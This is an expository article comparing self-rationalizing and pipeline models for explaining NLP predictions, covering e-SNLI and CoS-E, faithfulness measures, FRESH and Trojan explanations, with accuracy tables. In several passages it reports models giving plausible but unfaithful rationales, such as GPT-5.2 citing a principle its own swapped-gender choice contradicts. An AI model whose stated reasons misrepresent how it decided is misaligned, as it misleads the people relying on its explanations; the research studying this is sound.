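# Self-Rationalizing Models and Pipeline Models: Two Ways to Explain a Model's Predictions

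## Two ways to build a model that explains its predictions

A language model that classifies text or answers questions normally returns only an answer. Some models also return a reason for it, which researchers call a rationale or an explanation. These models follow one of two main designs. A self-rationalizing model uses a single network to produce the answer and the rationale together. A pipeline uses two networks, where the first writes or extracts a rationale and the second predicts an answer from it.

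Self-rationalization is the usual choice when the rationale is free text, and by 2022 many researchers considered it the better one. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) cited earlier findings that it gives better task performance and better rationales than pipelines. Most of the direct comparisons behind that view date from 2018 to 2022 and used models with fewer than a billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

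People want rationales for different purposes. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, mention debugging, measuring bias, and checking robustness and privacy, which are mostly developers' concerns. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes more about end users. Someone using a model to check a factual claim has to decide whether to rely on its verdict, and a bare "true" or "false" gives them little basis for deciding.

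### Extractive and free-text rationales

An extractive rationale consists only of words or sentences selected from the input. If a model labels a film review negative, the phrase "the acting was terrible" from the review may be enough to explain the label. A free-text rationale is in the model's own words and may add knowledge that isn't in the input.

Some tasks need explanations that add knowledge missing from the input. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, released a dataset called CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), which includes this question: "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". Marking "hamburger with friends" identifies the relevant words but doesn't explain that people usually enjoy a shared meal. The human annotator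 added that knowledge: "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) released a dataset of the same name, in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, the first sentence describes a laughing child in a swing with a dark-haired woman standing behind her, and the second describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The correct label is "neutral" because the first sentence neither establishes nor rules out the second. Highlighting "child", "woman", "mother" and "daughter" would show where the sentences differ, but not why the difference leaves the question open. The annotator's sentence gives the reason: "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

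### One question through both designs

From here on, I stands for the input, R for the rationale and O for the output (the predicted label). An arrow runs from what a model receives to what it produces, so a self-rationalizing model is written I→OR. A strict pipeline, whose second model receives only the rationale, is written I→R; R→O.

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) built both kinds of model from T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter model that takes text as input and generates text. The hamburger question passes through the models' components as follows.

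| Component | Text it receives | Text it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rationalizing model (I→OR) | "explain cos_e question:", then the hamburger question in full, then "choice: have fun choice: tasty choice: indigestion" | "have fun", and then "explanation: having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do" |
| Pipeline, first model (I→R) | The same text | Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time. |
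| Pipeline, second model (R→O) | cos_e choice: have fun choice: tasty choice: indigestion explanation: Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time. | have fun |

The first row shows a real output of the trained model. The pipeline rows use the human annotator's rationale, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did in their own illustration, so the difference in quality between the rows is not evidence about the designs. The real output repeats the answer and offers almost no reason for it. Researchers call this label leakage, which means that the rationale reveals the label so directly that a reader could guess the label from the rationale alone.

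In the pipeline, the second model never receives the question. It has to pick an option after reading one sentence about hamburgers and good times. It still needs to see the three answer choices, so even a strict pipeline hides only part of the input on this task. On the swing example, the pipeline can hide the whole input because the three possible labels never change. The second model receives the rationale about children and daughters without either of the original sentences. Strict pipelines offer a limited guarantee of faithfulness because of this restriction on what the second model sees. The pipeline also needs a second copy of T5, which brings the total to 440 million parameters.

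### What "fully differentiable" means

A neural network learns using gradients. For each weight, training computes how a small change would affect the error, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This works only if a smooth chain of calculations connects the weight to the error.

A self-rationalizing model has two kinds of error, one for the label and one for the rationale, and gradients from both reach the same network. Camburu and colleagues added them up with a weight α:

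L_total = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

They needed the weight because the explanation error sums over every word in the explanation and would otherwise be much larger than the label error. They tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and got the best validation accuracy at 0.6. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, found a simpler method that needs no special loss. They put the word "explain" in front of the input and trained T5 to write the label, then "explanation:", then the rationale, as one string of text. Without "explain", the same model writes only the label, so training can mix examples with and without human rationales.

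In a pipeline, the first network passes its rationale to the second as words. Words are discrete and cannot be varied by small amounts, so no gradient flows from the second network back to the first. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained the two networks separately and gave the first no correct labels, so the second network's errors did not change the first.

Joint training links label and rationale less tightly than the phrase "fully differentiable" might suggest. In the joint model of Camburu and colleagues, the part that generates the explanation receives the correct label during training and the predicted label only at test time, so the explanation error never propagates back through the model's own choice of label. The architecture ensures only that the label error and the explanation error both update the shared layers that encode the input.

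A model can also work from a rationale without a break in the gradient. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, noted that methods for faithful extractive rationales usually relied on pipelines or reinforcement learning, and offered a differentiable alternative. Their model attempts the task from each candidate rationale separately and learns to give high scores to the rationales that let it do the task best.

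### Three design choices

The distinction between self-rationalizing and pipeline models combines three decisions that a designer can make separately: whether to use one model or two, whether to condition the rationale on an answer, and whether to let the predictor see the original input.

CAGE, the system that Rajani and colleagues built on CoS-E, is an input-visible pipeline, written I→R; IR→O. One language model writes an explanation from the question and the choices, and a second model receives the question, the explanation and the choices. CAGE has two stages, like a strict pipeline, but it needs a separate label because its predictor can ignore the explanation and answer from the question.

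*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tests all four combinations of the other two choices. Two of the models are two-stage, meaning they feed explanations into a separate task model, and the other two train a single model to both predict and explain. Within each pair, one model writes its explanation from the input alone and the other writes it for a particular answer. The two-stage model that explains particular answers writes an explanation for every possible answer, then scores each answer together with its explanation. Both two-stage models also give the task model the input, so neither is a strict pipeline, and the results can't show whether hiding the input helps or hurts.

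A single model can write either its label or its rationale first. An answer-first model writes the label, then a rationale that depends on it. A rationale-first model writes the label last, as in chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out steps before it answers. Both count as self-rationalizing. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, a 2025 evaluation of such models, defines the term as generating a label and a free-text explanation jointly, without specifying the order. Ross and colleagues put the label first in all their models, citing earlier evidence that this order works better in fine-tuning. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 recent large models and randomized the order.

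| Design | Models | Rationale conditioned on an answer? | Predictor sees the input? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I→OR, answer-first | One | Yes | Yes | WT5 |
| I→OR, rationale-first | One | No | Yes | Chain-of-thought reasoning |
| I→R; R→O (strict pipeline) | Two | No | No | The T5 pipeline above |
| I→R; IR→O (input-visible pipeline) | Two | No | Yes | CAGE |
| Input-visible pipeline with a rationale for each answer | Two | Yes | Yes | The two-stage answer-conditioned model in the grid |

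### Names that clash

Papers are inconsistent in how they name these designs. Camburu and colleagues called a strict pipeline "ExplainThenPredict" and their joint model "PredictAndExplain". Rajani and colleagues used "explain-and-then-predict" for CAGE, whose predictor also receives the question. Ross and colleagues then listed "explain-then-predict" as another name for self-rationalizing models, citing Camburu and colleagues, who had used it for a strict pipeline.

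The term "rationalization" is also confusing. Rajani et al. and Hase et al. say a model rationalizes when it explains a given answer and reasons when it writes an explanation from the input alone. *Rationalization Models for Text-to-SQL* (2025), which concerns turning questions into database queries, makes the same distinction but calls an explanation a "rationale" if it comes before the answer is known and a "rationalization" if it comes after. By that usage, a self-rationalizing model that writes its rationale first does not rationalize, so the arrow notation is less likely to mislead than the names.

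### The two main tasks and their datasets

Most research on free-text rationales uses two tasks. The swing example is from one of them, natural language inference, in which a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). e-SNLI adds human explanations to the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset. It has 549,367 pairs for training, 9,842 for validation and 9,824 for testing.

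Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk received each pair with its correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and then wrote an explanation using at least half of them. Camburu and colleagues asked for self-contained explanations that make sense to somebody who has not read the pair, preferring "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women". This instruction favours strict pipelines, because a model without the input can use self-contained explanations. When the team graded 1,000 explanations by hand, it found an error rate of 9.62 percent overall and 19.55 percent on entailment pairs, where workers often justified only part of the hypothesis.

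The hamburger question is an example of commonsense question answering, where the choices differ from question to question and the answer depends on everyday knowledge. CoS-E adds explanations to the CommonsenseQA dataset and has two versions. Version 1.0 has 7,610 training and 950 validation questions with three choices each. Version 1.11 has 9,741 training and 1,221 validation questions with five choices each. Neither version has explanations for the test questions, so researchers usually report results on the validation set. For each question, one annotator who knew the correct answer wrote an explanation, under much looser rules than those for e-SNLI.

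Version 1.11 of CoS-E is noisy. Narang and colleagues found a question about kissing boys, with the answer "cooties", whose explanation was "american horror comedy film directed". Wiegreffe and Marasović counted 529 copies of "rivers flow trough valleys" (the misspelling is in the data), 134 of "health complications" and 522 variants of "this word is the most relevant". Together they make up about 11 percent of the 10,962 explanations. Narang and colleagues also asked crowd raters whether the datasets' own explanations supported the correct labels. The raters accepted 78 percent of a sample from e-SNLI and 16 percent of a sample from CoS-E.

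A model that learns to imitate such text will also learn the noise, so a poor rationale score on version 1.11 may reflect the data more than the model's design. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore also reported results on version 1.0. Ross and colleagues used ECQA, a different collection of human explanations for CommonsenseQA.

### How to judge a model and its rationales

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the model predicts the correct label. A rationale affects accuracy only if producing or reading it changes the prediction.

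In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for separating two qualities of rationales that many earlier papers had conflated. Plausibility is how convincing people find a rationale. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. They argued that faithfulness is a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and so loses something.

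A rationale can easily sound convincing without fully explaining the model's decision. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of "not taking active measures" because the numbers were equal. Many people would accept that reason. When the genders were swapped, the same principle should have led the model to continue again, but it swerved into the men. The stated principle was therefore at best part of what drove the first decision.

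Jacovi and Goldberg gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. The judge may then rely on reasoning that the model never used. Narang and colleagues conceded that their own model, WT5, might make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

Sufficiency means that the rationale is enough to reach the prediction without the input. The rationale "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is nearly sufficient, given the three choices. Strict pipelines depend on this property.

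Simulatability is how much a rationale helps a human or machine observer predict the model's output. Researchers often measure it as the observer's accuracy with the rationale minus the accuracy without it. A rationale that just restates the answer would score well on this measure, so Hase and colleagues devised leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), which averages the score over rationales that leak the answer and rationales that do not. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, with a human or a language model as the predictor.

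An explanation can help users even if it doesn't reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with those highlights than without them, but they would learn nothing about how the model reaches its answers.

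## What each design guarantees in theory

The strict pipeline's guarantee has an exact form. For any given rationale, nothing else in the input can affect the output:

p(O | I, R) = p(O | R)

In a pipeline model, the output O is conditionally independent of the input I given the rationale R. If two different questions with the same answer choices both lead the first model to write "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time," the second model has to treat them identically. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) calls such a model faithful by construction, because the explanation the user sees is the only text the predictor had.

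### What the predictor loses

The same restriction limits accuracy, since the predictor cannot recover anything the rationale leaves out. In an example from Camburu and colleagues on natural language inference, "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park".

Imagine that the first model writes "A woman is a person" for ten sentence pairs, of which six are entailments and four are contradictions. The predictor reads the same five words every time. Its best policy is always to answer "entailment", which gets six right, while a model that reads the pairs could get all ten. If Y is the correct label, the highest accuracy that any predictor can reach from rationales alone is

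E[ max_y p(Y = y | R) ]

The ceiling is the average, over all rationales, of the share of cases that have the rationale's most common label. Because the first model writes the rationale R from the input I alone, this ceiling cannot be higher than the ceiling for a predictor that reads I.

A more explicit rationale can often avoid the ambiguity. For the contradiction pair, Camburu and colleagues suggested writing that there "cannot be no person in the park" if a woman is there, which is enough to reveal the label. Most explanations in e-SNLI are that explicit. A network that the team trained to predict labels from the human explanations alone reached 96.83 percent accuracy on the test set. The highest accuracy a pipeline could reach on this dataset is therefore high, at least with human rationales. But a strict pipeline then depends on rationales that reveal the label, which researchers elsewhere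 would count as label leakage. Wiegreffe and colleagues later found that human rationales for commonsense questions are less often sufficient to identify the answer.

### What a joint model rules out

A joint model assigns a probability to each combination of label and rationale. The chain rule of probability splits that joint probability in two ways:

Answer-first: p(O, R | I) = p(O | I) · p(R | I, O)

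Rationale-first: p(O, R | I) = p(R | I) · p(O | I, R)

Both equations hold for any joint distribution. The designs differ in which one they compute, because a model's earlier text can influence its later text, but not the reverse.

An answer-first model chooses its label before it writes the rationale. The rationale can fit the label closely, but it cannot have contributed to it, and stopping the model after the label would leave the prediction unchanged. The exception is a decoding procedure that searches for the most probable whole string, because the rationale's probability then affects which label is chosen. The rationale might still accurately describe how the network reached its label, but the architecture does not guarantee this.

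In a rationale-first model, the rationale can affect the label but doesn't have to, because the model still has access to the input and p(O | I, R) may equal p(O | I). A strict pipeline computes p(R | I) · p(O | R), which is the rationale-first factorization with I removed from the last term. That removal alone guarantees that the input can affect the label only through the rationale. An input-visible pipeline also splits the work between two networks, but it lacks this guarantee because it keeps I in the last term.

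Wiegreffe and colleagues also suggested that a large enough joint model might learn to label inputs and to imitate human rationales equally well without relying on shared information in its parameters. They concluded that nobody should treat a joint model's rationales as faithful without further tests.

### Learning which words to keep

The idea of making a predictor work from its own rationale comes from research on extractive rationales. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks on beer reviews whose writers had rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate. The networks had to predict a rating and select the words that justified it. For a beer rated five stars for appearance, a good rationale was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The training data contained ratings but no rationales.

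The first network, the generator, gives each word a probability of selection and then draws a string z of ones and zeros, where z_t = 1 means that it keeps word t. The second network, which Lei and colleagues call the encoder, reads only the kept words and predicts the rating. Training minimizes the expected value of

cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σ_t |z_t − z_{t−1}|

where x is the review and y is the true rating. The squared error pushes the generator towards rationales that are sufficient. The λ₁ term charges for every word kept, and the λ₂ term charges for every switch between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words.

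For appearance, 96.3 percent of the selected words came from sentences that annotators had marked as about appearance, compared with 80.6 percent for an attention-based network and 38.3 percent for a simpler classifier. These figures measure agreement with people, so they are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

Lei and colleagues also tested their method on finding similar questions in a forum about the Ubuntu operating system. A model that kept about 12 percent of the words scored 54.6 on a standard retrieval measure, while one that read the full body of each question scored 53.0. Removing text cannot raise the best performance that is theoretically possible, but a trained predictor can still do better without the text if it was mostly a distraction.

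Training such a pair of networks is difficult because the ones and zeros break the gradient. Nor can training average over every possible selection: a 145-word review, which is about average for the beer data, has 2¹⁴⁵ of them, or more than 10⁴³. Lei and colleagues instead sampled a few selections and used an estimate in the style of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm:

gradient ≈ average over samples of cost(z, x, y) · ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ

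Here θ stands for the generator's weights. The update makes higher-cost selections less likely relative to lower-cost ones. But each selection has only one cost, so the update can penalize a useful word that was drawn along with useless ones. Another small set of samples may move the weights in a different direction. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) describes another, "chicken and egg" problem: the generator needs a good predictor to learn which words matter, while the predictor needs good selections to learn the task. The paper addresses this by training small models partly on the rationales of a larger one.

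Jain and colleagues measured the instability by training one version of Lei and colleagues' model on film-review sentences with five random seeds. Its score ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. They also found that the model tended to select either the whole text or none of it. They saw the same tendency in a 2019 method by Bastings and colleagues, which replaced the sampled gradient with a differentiable approximation.

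### FRESH: training the stages separately

Jain and colleagues avoided the problem by not training the selector and predictor together. Their method, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), has three steps:

1. A support model learns the task from the full text. The pipeline ignores its predictions and uses it only to give each word an importance score, based on attention weights or gradients.
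2. An extractor turns the scores into a rationale. It keeps either the highest-scoring words or the unbroken passage with the highest total score, up to a fixed share of the text.
3. A new classifier trains on the extracted words alone and makes the final prediction from them.

The support model and the classifier are both versions of BERT, a pretrained text encoder. The importance scores don't need to reflect how the support model works, because the guarantee concerns only the classifier.

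The table gives the best variant of each method. The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages over the classes.

| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences (SST) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Topic of news items (AG News) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
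| Findings of medical trials (Evidence Inference) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of full film reviews (Movies) | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 |
| Whether an answer about a passage is true (MultiRC) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

FRESH nearly matches the full-text model on long documents. Its biggest loss is on SST, where the average sentence has 17 words and the classifier sees only three or four of them. Comparing FRESH with Bastings and colleagues' method may be unfair to the latter, which blanks out word vectors in a way that Jain and colleagues thought could harm BERT. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) ran that method on a smaller recurrent network, which did as well or better. They found that both methods predicted about as well as full-text models on data from a different source, such as restaurant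 reviews after training on film reviews.

Jain and colleagues also had people do the classifier's job. Three crowdworkers read each rationale for 100 test cases from Movies and 100 from MultiRC, guessed the label, and rated their confidence and how easy the text was to read. With unbroken passages from FRESH, the majority guess was right for 92 of the 100 film reviews, compared with 99 for human rationales and 84 for random passages of the same length. On MultiRC the figures were 69, 87 and 65.

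The claim that the rationales are faithful depends on the architecture alone, because the study tested only whether people find them sufficient and readable. Almost any third of a film review seems to reveal the verdict, and a lead of four questions over random text on MultiRC is too small to mean much. The workers did find unbroken passages much easier to read than scattered words on MultiRC, rating the passages 3.68 out of 5 and the scattered words 2.50.

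### Scoring every sentence separately

The differentiable model of Glockner and colleagues offers a similar guarantee from a single network, without sampling. To check a claim against a document, their network reads the claim with each sentence in turn, and once with no sentence at all. Each reading i gives a prediction with a loss l_i and a confidence c_i, which is the network's highest score for any label. A softmax function turns the confidences into positive weights w_i that add up to one, and training minimizes

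Σ_i w_i · l_i

Because the weights must add up to one, the network can reduce this total only by favouring the sentences from which it predicts well, not by ignoring every sentence. At test time, it uses the sentence with the highest confidence as the rationale and outputs the prediction from that sentence.

On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, this model was 90.1 percent accurate without training on human rationales. A BERT model that read the whole document reached 90.2 percent, and a pipeline trained on human rationales reached 87.8. The ranking was the same on MultiRC, where this model scored 66.8 percent, BERT 67.7 and the pipeline 65.0. On Movies, this model scored only 60.6 percent, compared with 90.1 for BERT and 86.0 for the pipeline. Glockner and colleagues attributed the low score to the small training set, the long documents and reviews that often contain evidence for both verdicts.

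This design also makes the selection easier to understand than a pipeline does. The model scores each sentence using only that sentence and the claim, then chooses the one that gives the most confident prediction, without a separate selector reading the whole document first. However, the guarantee applies only to whole sentences, so it doesn't show which words in the chosen sentence mattered.

### A faithful rationale that explains nothing

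The argument for extractive pipelines has changed little since 2016. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still argues that restricting the classifier to the selected words ensures that those words were responsible for the classification. That is true of the classifier, but it doesn't explain how the selector chose the words.

Suppose a pipeline classifies two reviews, "Overall, the acting was terrible." and "Overall, the acting was superb." A useful rationale for the first would be "the acting was terrible". But a selector and predictor that train together could also arrive at a code in which the selector keeps the comma if the review is negative and the full stop if it is positive. The predictor then only has to learn that a comma means "negative". It labels both reviews correctly. Because its output depends only on the rationale, the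 pipeline meets the formal definition of faithfulness, even though a user can't learn anything about the decision from a highlighted comma.

Lei and colleagues' objective even rewards this code. In their beer experiments, they set λ₂ to twice λ₁. The penalty is then 4λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 8λ₁ for keeping the four-word phrase and λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 5λ₁ for keeping the comma. If both lead to the correct rating, the comma is the better solution under this objective.

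Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved a general version of this result. The proof assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many input features as classes, and that the predictor receives the positions the selector kept. Under these conditions, if the objective penalizes each extra feature, the best solution for a jointly trained pair never selects more than one. On images of handwritten digits, they showed that an existing method called L2X reached 96 percent accuracy from a single selected pixel. One pixel's brightness cannot identify a digit, so the accuracy came from the selector, which had classified the digit itself and encoded the result in the pixel's position.

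Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, called these Trojan explanations and looked for signs of them in text models. They trained a separate classifier to guess a pipeline's decision from the pattern of kept and dropped positions, without seeing any words. On IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50 percent, it guessed right 69 percent of the time for Lei and colleagues' model and 54 percent of the time for FRESH. FRESH's patterns were less predictive of the decision on four of the five datasets where the test covered both methods. They acknowledged that this doesn't prove the predictors used the signal. The patterns could also differ for harmless reasons, for example if angry reviewers tend to put their verdict first.

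Separate training is a good but incomplete defence. FRESH does not train its extractor to help the classifier, so the two cannot learn a shared code. But the support model has been trained on the task, and its selections may still differ by label in ways that the classifier can detect. Jethani and colleagues went further and trained the predictor first, on random subsets of the input. Random selection retains commas in good and bad reviews alike, so it gives the predictor no basis for associating commas with either.

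That remedy requires a predictor that can handle an enormous number of possible subsets. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) kept joint training and changed what happens to the removed features. In its example, a café's profit depends on hot chocolate sales in cool weather and iced drink sales in warm weather. Temperature always matters, but a jointly trained pair can blank it out on every warm day and use the blank to signal "warm". In simulations with two equally likely conditions, two older joint methods identified the deciding feature only about 51 and 58 percent of the time. *Hide&Seek* replaced removed values with random draws from the same feature's distribution so that they no longer stood out, and its median identification rate was 100 percent. The experiments used numerical tables and images, so the result may not carry over to text.

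Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that the generator's own selections can create a correlation between a meaningless phrase and a label, even if the original data contain none. Their correction outperformed recent extraction methods on six text and two graph datasets.

### When the selector makes the decision

A rationale can mislead even if it contains no code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined this review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but has also learned from human rationales that people don't highlight such words. It may predict "negative" because of "Iran" but select "disappointed", which leads the predictor to predict "negative" too. The highlight looks reasonable, and the predictor did use it, yet changing "Iran"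 to "Hawaii" would change the outcome. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a hidden "predict-select-predict" process, in which the selector's prediction determines the outcome before the predictor makes its own.

Jain and colleagues conceded that FRESH cannot readily explain why it selected a given rationale. Requiring rationales to be comprehensive as well as sufficient can partly address this. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) defines a rationale as comprehensive if the label cannot be inferred from the words left out. Some methods enforce this by training a second predictor on the leftover words and penalizing the selector if that predictor succeeds. If "Iran" is a strong enough clue, this should push the selector to highlight it. Selecting whole sentences, as Glockner and colleagues do, would also have highlighted the word here, but only because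 both clues are in the same sentence.

Jacovi and Goldberg's "predict-select-verify" scheme reverses the pipeline's order. A predictor first decides from the full text. A selector then looks for a passage on which the same predictor reaches the same decision, and the system checks that it does. Because the decision comes first, the selector cannot influence it or reduce accuracy. This also addresses their complaint that pipelines make more errors in order to provide explanations, while people can highlight the grounds for a decision without getting worse at it. On SST, for example, FRESH's drop from 0.90 to 0.81 means 90 percent more errors. However, the scheme gives up the pipeline's main guarantee, because words outside the highlight may have influenced the decision.

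### The label that a generator has to guess

A related objection applies to free-text pipelines. The first model receives no label, but its explanation usually determines which label the pipeline predicts. *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) illustrates this because it writes an explanation for every possible label. In one example, the premise describes two women embracing while holding takeaway packages, and the hypothesis describes sisters hugging goodbye after lunch. The explanation for entailment is "Sisters are women." The explanation for contradiction is "The women cannot be embracing if they are hugging goodbye", and the one for neutral is "Two women embracing does not imply they are sisters hugging goodbye."

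A generator that writes only one explanation has to favour one of the possible labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore argue that it must first predict a label implicitly. The second model can do little more than recover that label from the explanation, and it can't correct a wrong one because it doesn't see the original sentences.

They also point out that the same text can serve several tasks, such as identifying word meanings and working out what each pronoun refers to. A generator that sees only the text would write the same rationale for all of them. Naming the task in the input solves this problem, and their own T5 models receive a task name, but the name doesn't tell the generator which label to explain.

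NILE writes an explanation for every label, so it doesn't need to guess a label early and can leave the choice to a later stage. A defender of the strict pipeline could also argue that the implicit label isn't a flaw. Camburu and colleagues thought it more natural to work out the explanation first and then use it to decide on the label. In good reasoning the conclusion follows from the steps, so a complete explanation should imply an answer. The implicit label is a problem only if the generator chose it in some other way and then wrote an explanation to fit.

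Camburu and colleagues found some evidence that such shortcuts produce poor explanations. They trained networks that saw only the second sentence of each pair, where word associations are almost the only clue. On the first 100 test examples, the network that predicted labels got 66 right, while the one that wrote explanations earned a total of 6.83 points for correctness, including partial credit. A correct explanation is therefore reasonable evidence that the generator used both sentences. A strict pipeline cannot guarantee that it did, because the second model would return the same label for the same explanation however the first model produced it.

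## Training experiments: accuracy of joint models and strict pipelines

In theory, a strict pipeline can at best match a model that reads the whole input. How far it falls short depends on how good its rationales are, so the gap has to be measured experimentally. Camburu and colleagues (2018) and Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) trained joint models, strict pipelines and models that predict only the label on the same free-text data. In both studies, the joint model was more accurate than the pipeline but no more accurate than the label-only model.

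### Recurrent networks on e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues started from InferSent, an existing network for natural language inference. Its recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, turns the premise into a vector u and the hypothesis into a vector v. InferSent then joins u, v, their absolute difference |u − v| and their elementwise product into one vector, and a small classifier predicts the label from it.

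The joint model keeps all of this and adds a decoder, another recurrent network that generates the explanation. The decoder receives the same features as the classifier and takes the label as its first word. Training minimizes the weighted sum of label and explanation errors described earlier.

To make a pipeline, the team removed the classifier and the label, so the remaining network learned only to write explanations. A separate network learned to predict labels from explanations alone. The team built two versions of the explanation network. The decoder in the plain version used only the combined features, while the decoder in the attention version could also use individual words from both sentences.

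| Model | Test accuracy (%), mean over runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 84.01 | 0.25 |
| Joint model | 83.96 | 0.26 |
| Strict pipeline, plain | 81.59 | 0.45 |
| Strict pipeline, with attention | 81.71 | 0.36 |

The joint model's shortfall of 0.05 points is much smaller than the variation between runs, so producing explanations did not measurably reduce its accuracy. The pipelines were about 2.3 points behind the joint model, too large a gap to be due to chance. However, this comparison somewhat favoured the joint model, because the team chose the joint model's settings by label accuracy on the validation set, but chose those of the pipeline's first network by how well it predicted the words of human explanations.

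The weak point was the first network's explanations. The second network reached 96.83 percent accuracy on human explanations, about 15 points higher than on explanations from the first network.

One test pair shows how this happens. The premise describes three young men in hoods standing in a street facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that three people in hoods pose for a picture. The correct label is entailment. The attention pipeline generated an explanation that standing there "does not mean they pose for a picture", and the second network predicted "neutral", which fits that explanation but is wrong for the pair. The plain pipeline predicted the correct label, but its explanation established only one of the three points it needed to make, that the men are people.

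A pipeline's accuracy therefore depends on whether the explanation points to the right label, which even a poor explanation can do. This may be why attention raised accuracy by only 0.12 points, even though the team graded the explanations generated with attention as correct considerably more often.

### T5 on three datasets

Wiegreffe and colleagues repeated the comparison by fine-tuning T5-Base, a model pretrained on a large amount of text. They also added commonsense questions, where rationales are harder to use without the input. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, with always choosing the most common label as a baseline. The e-SNLI figures are for the test set and the CoS-E figures for the validation set.

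| Dataset | Most common label | No rationale (I→O) | Joint model (I→OR) | Strict pipeline (I→R; R→O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 33.39 | 90.95 | 90.81 | 89.11 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 33.75 | 69.16 | 64.84 | 53.47 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 20.31 | 61.75 | 55.61 | 45.45 |

On all three datasets, the model without rationales is the most accurate, followed by the joint model and then the pipeline. The differences on e-SNLI are small and close to those found in 2018 with a very different network. The differences on the commonsense questions are large. Of the 950 questions in version 1.0, the joint model answers about 41 fewer correctly than the model without rationales, and the pipeline answers about 108 fewer correctly than the joint model.

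The pipeline was less accurate than the joint model despite having twice as many parameters. The extra parameters help little because each copy of T5 handles only half the task, and the second copy cannot use what the first has learned about the question. The two copies also have to run one after the other. A pipeline must write a rationale before it can predict a label, whereas an answer-first joint model can stop after the label if no rationale is needed.

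These results support the usual preference for joint models over strict pipelines, but not the idea that learning to explain makes a model more accurate. A developer who wanted only labels would have done best to train the model without rationales.

The size of the joint model's accuracy loss is less certain than its direction. Narang and colleagues trained a joint T5-Base model on CoS-E v1.11 that reached 59.4 percent, nearly four points more than the 55.61 in the table. Differences in training procedure can apparently explain much of a six-point gap on this dataset, but they are less likely to explain the pipeline's 16-point deficit against the model without rationales.

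### Poor rationales and missing input

A strict pipeline can fail in two ways. The first model may write a rationale that points to the wrong answer or to none, or the rationale may be good but leave out something the second model needs from the input. To isolate the second problem, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained one predictor on human rationales alone (R→O) and another on human rationales together with the input (IR→O). If the rationales were sufficient, the two would be equally accurate.

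| Dataset | Human rationale only | Human rationale and input | Gain from the input | Pipeline's own rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67 | 98.72 | +1.05 | 89.11 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 84.84 | 90.42 | +5.58 | 53.47 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 68.63 | 80.84 | +12.21 | 45.45 |

The human rationales are nearly sufficient on e-SNLI but clearly insufficient on CoS-E. A CoS-E rationale such as the one about hamburgers complements a question that the second model is not given, so the model has to solve a different and stranger task than the original.

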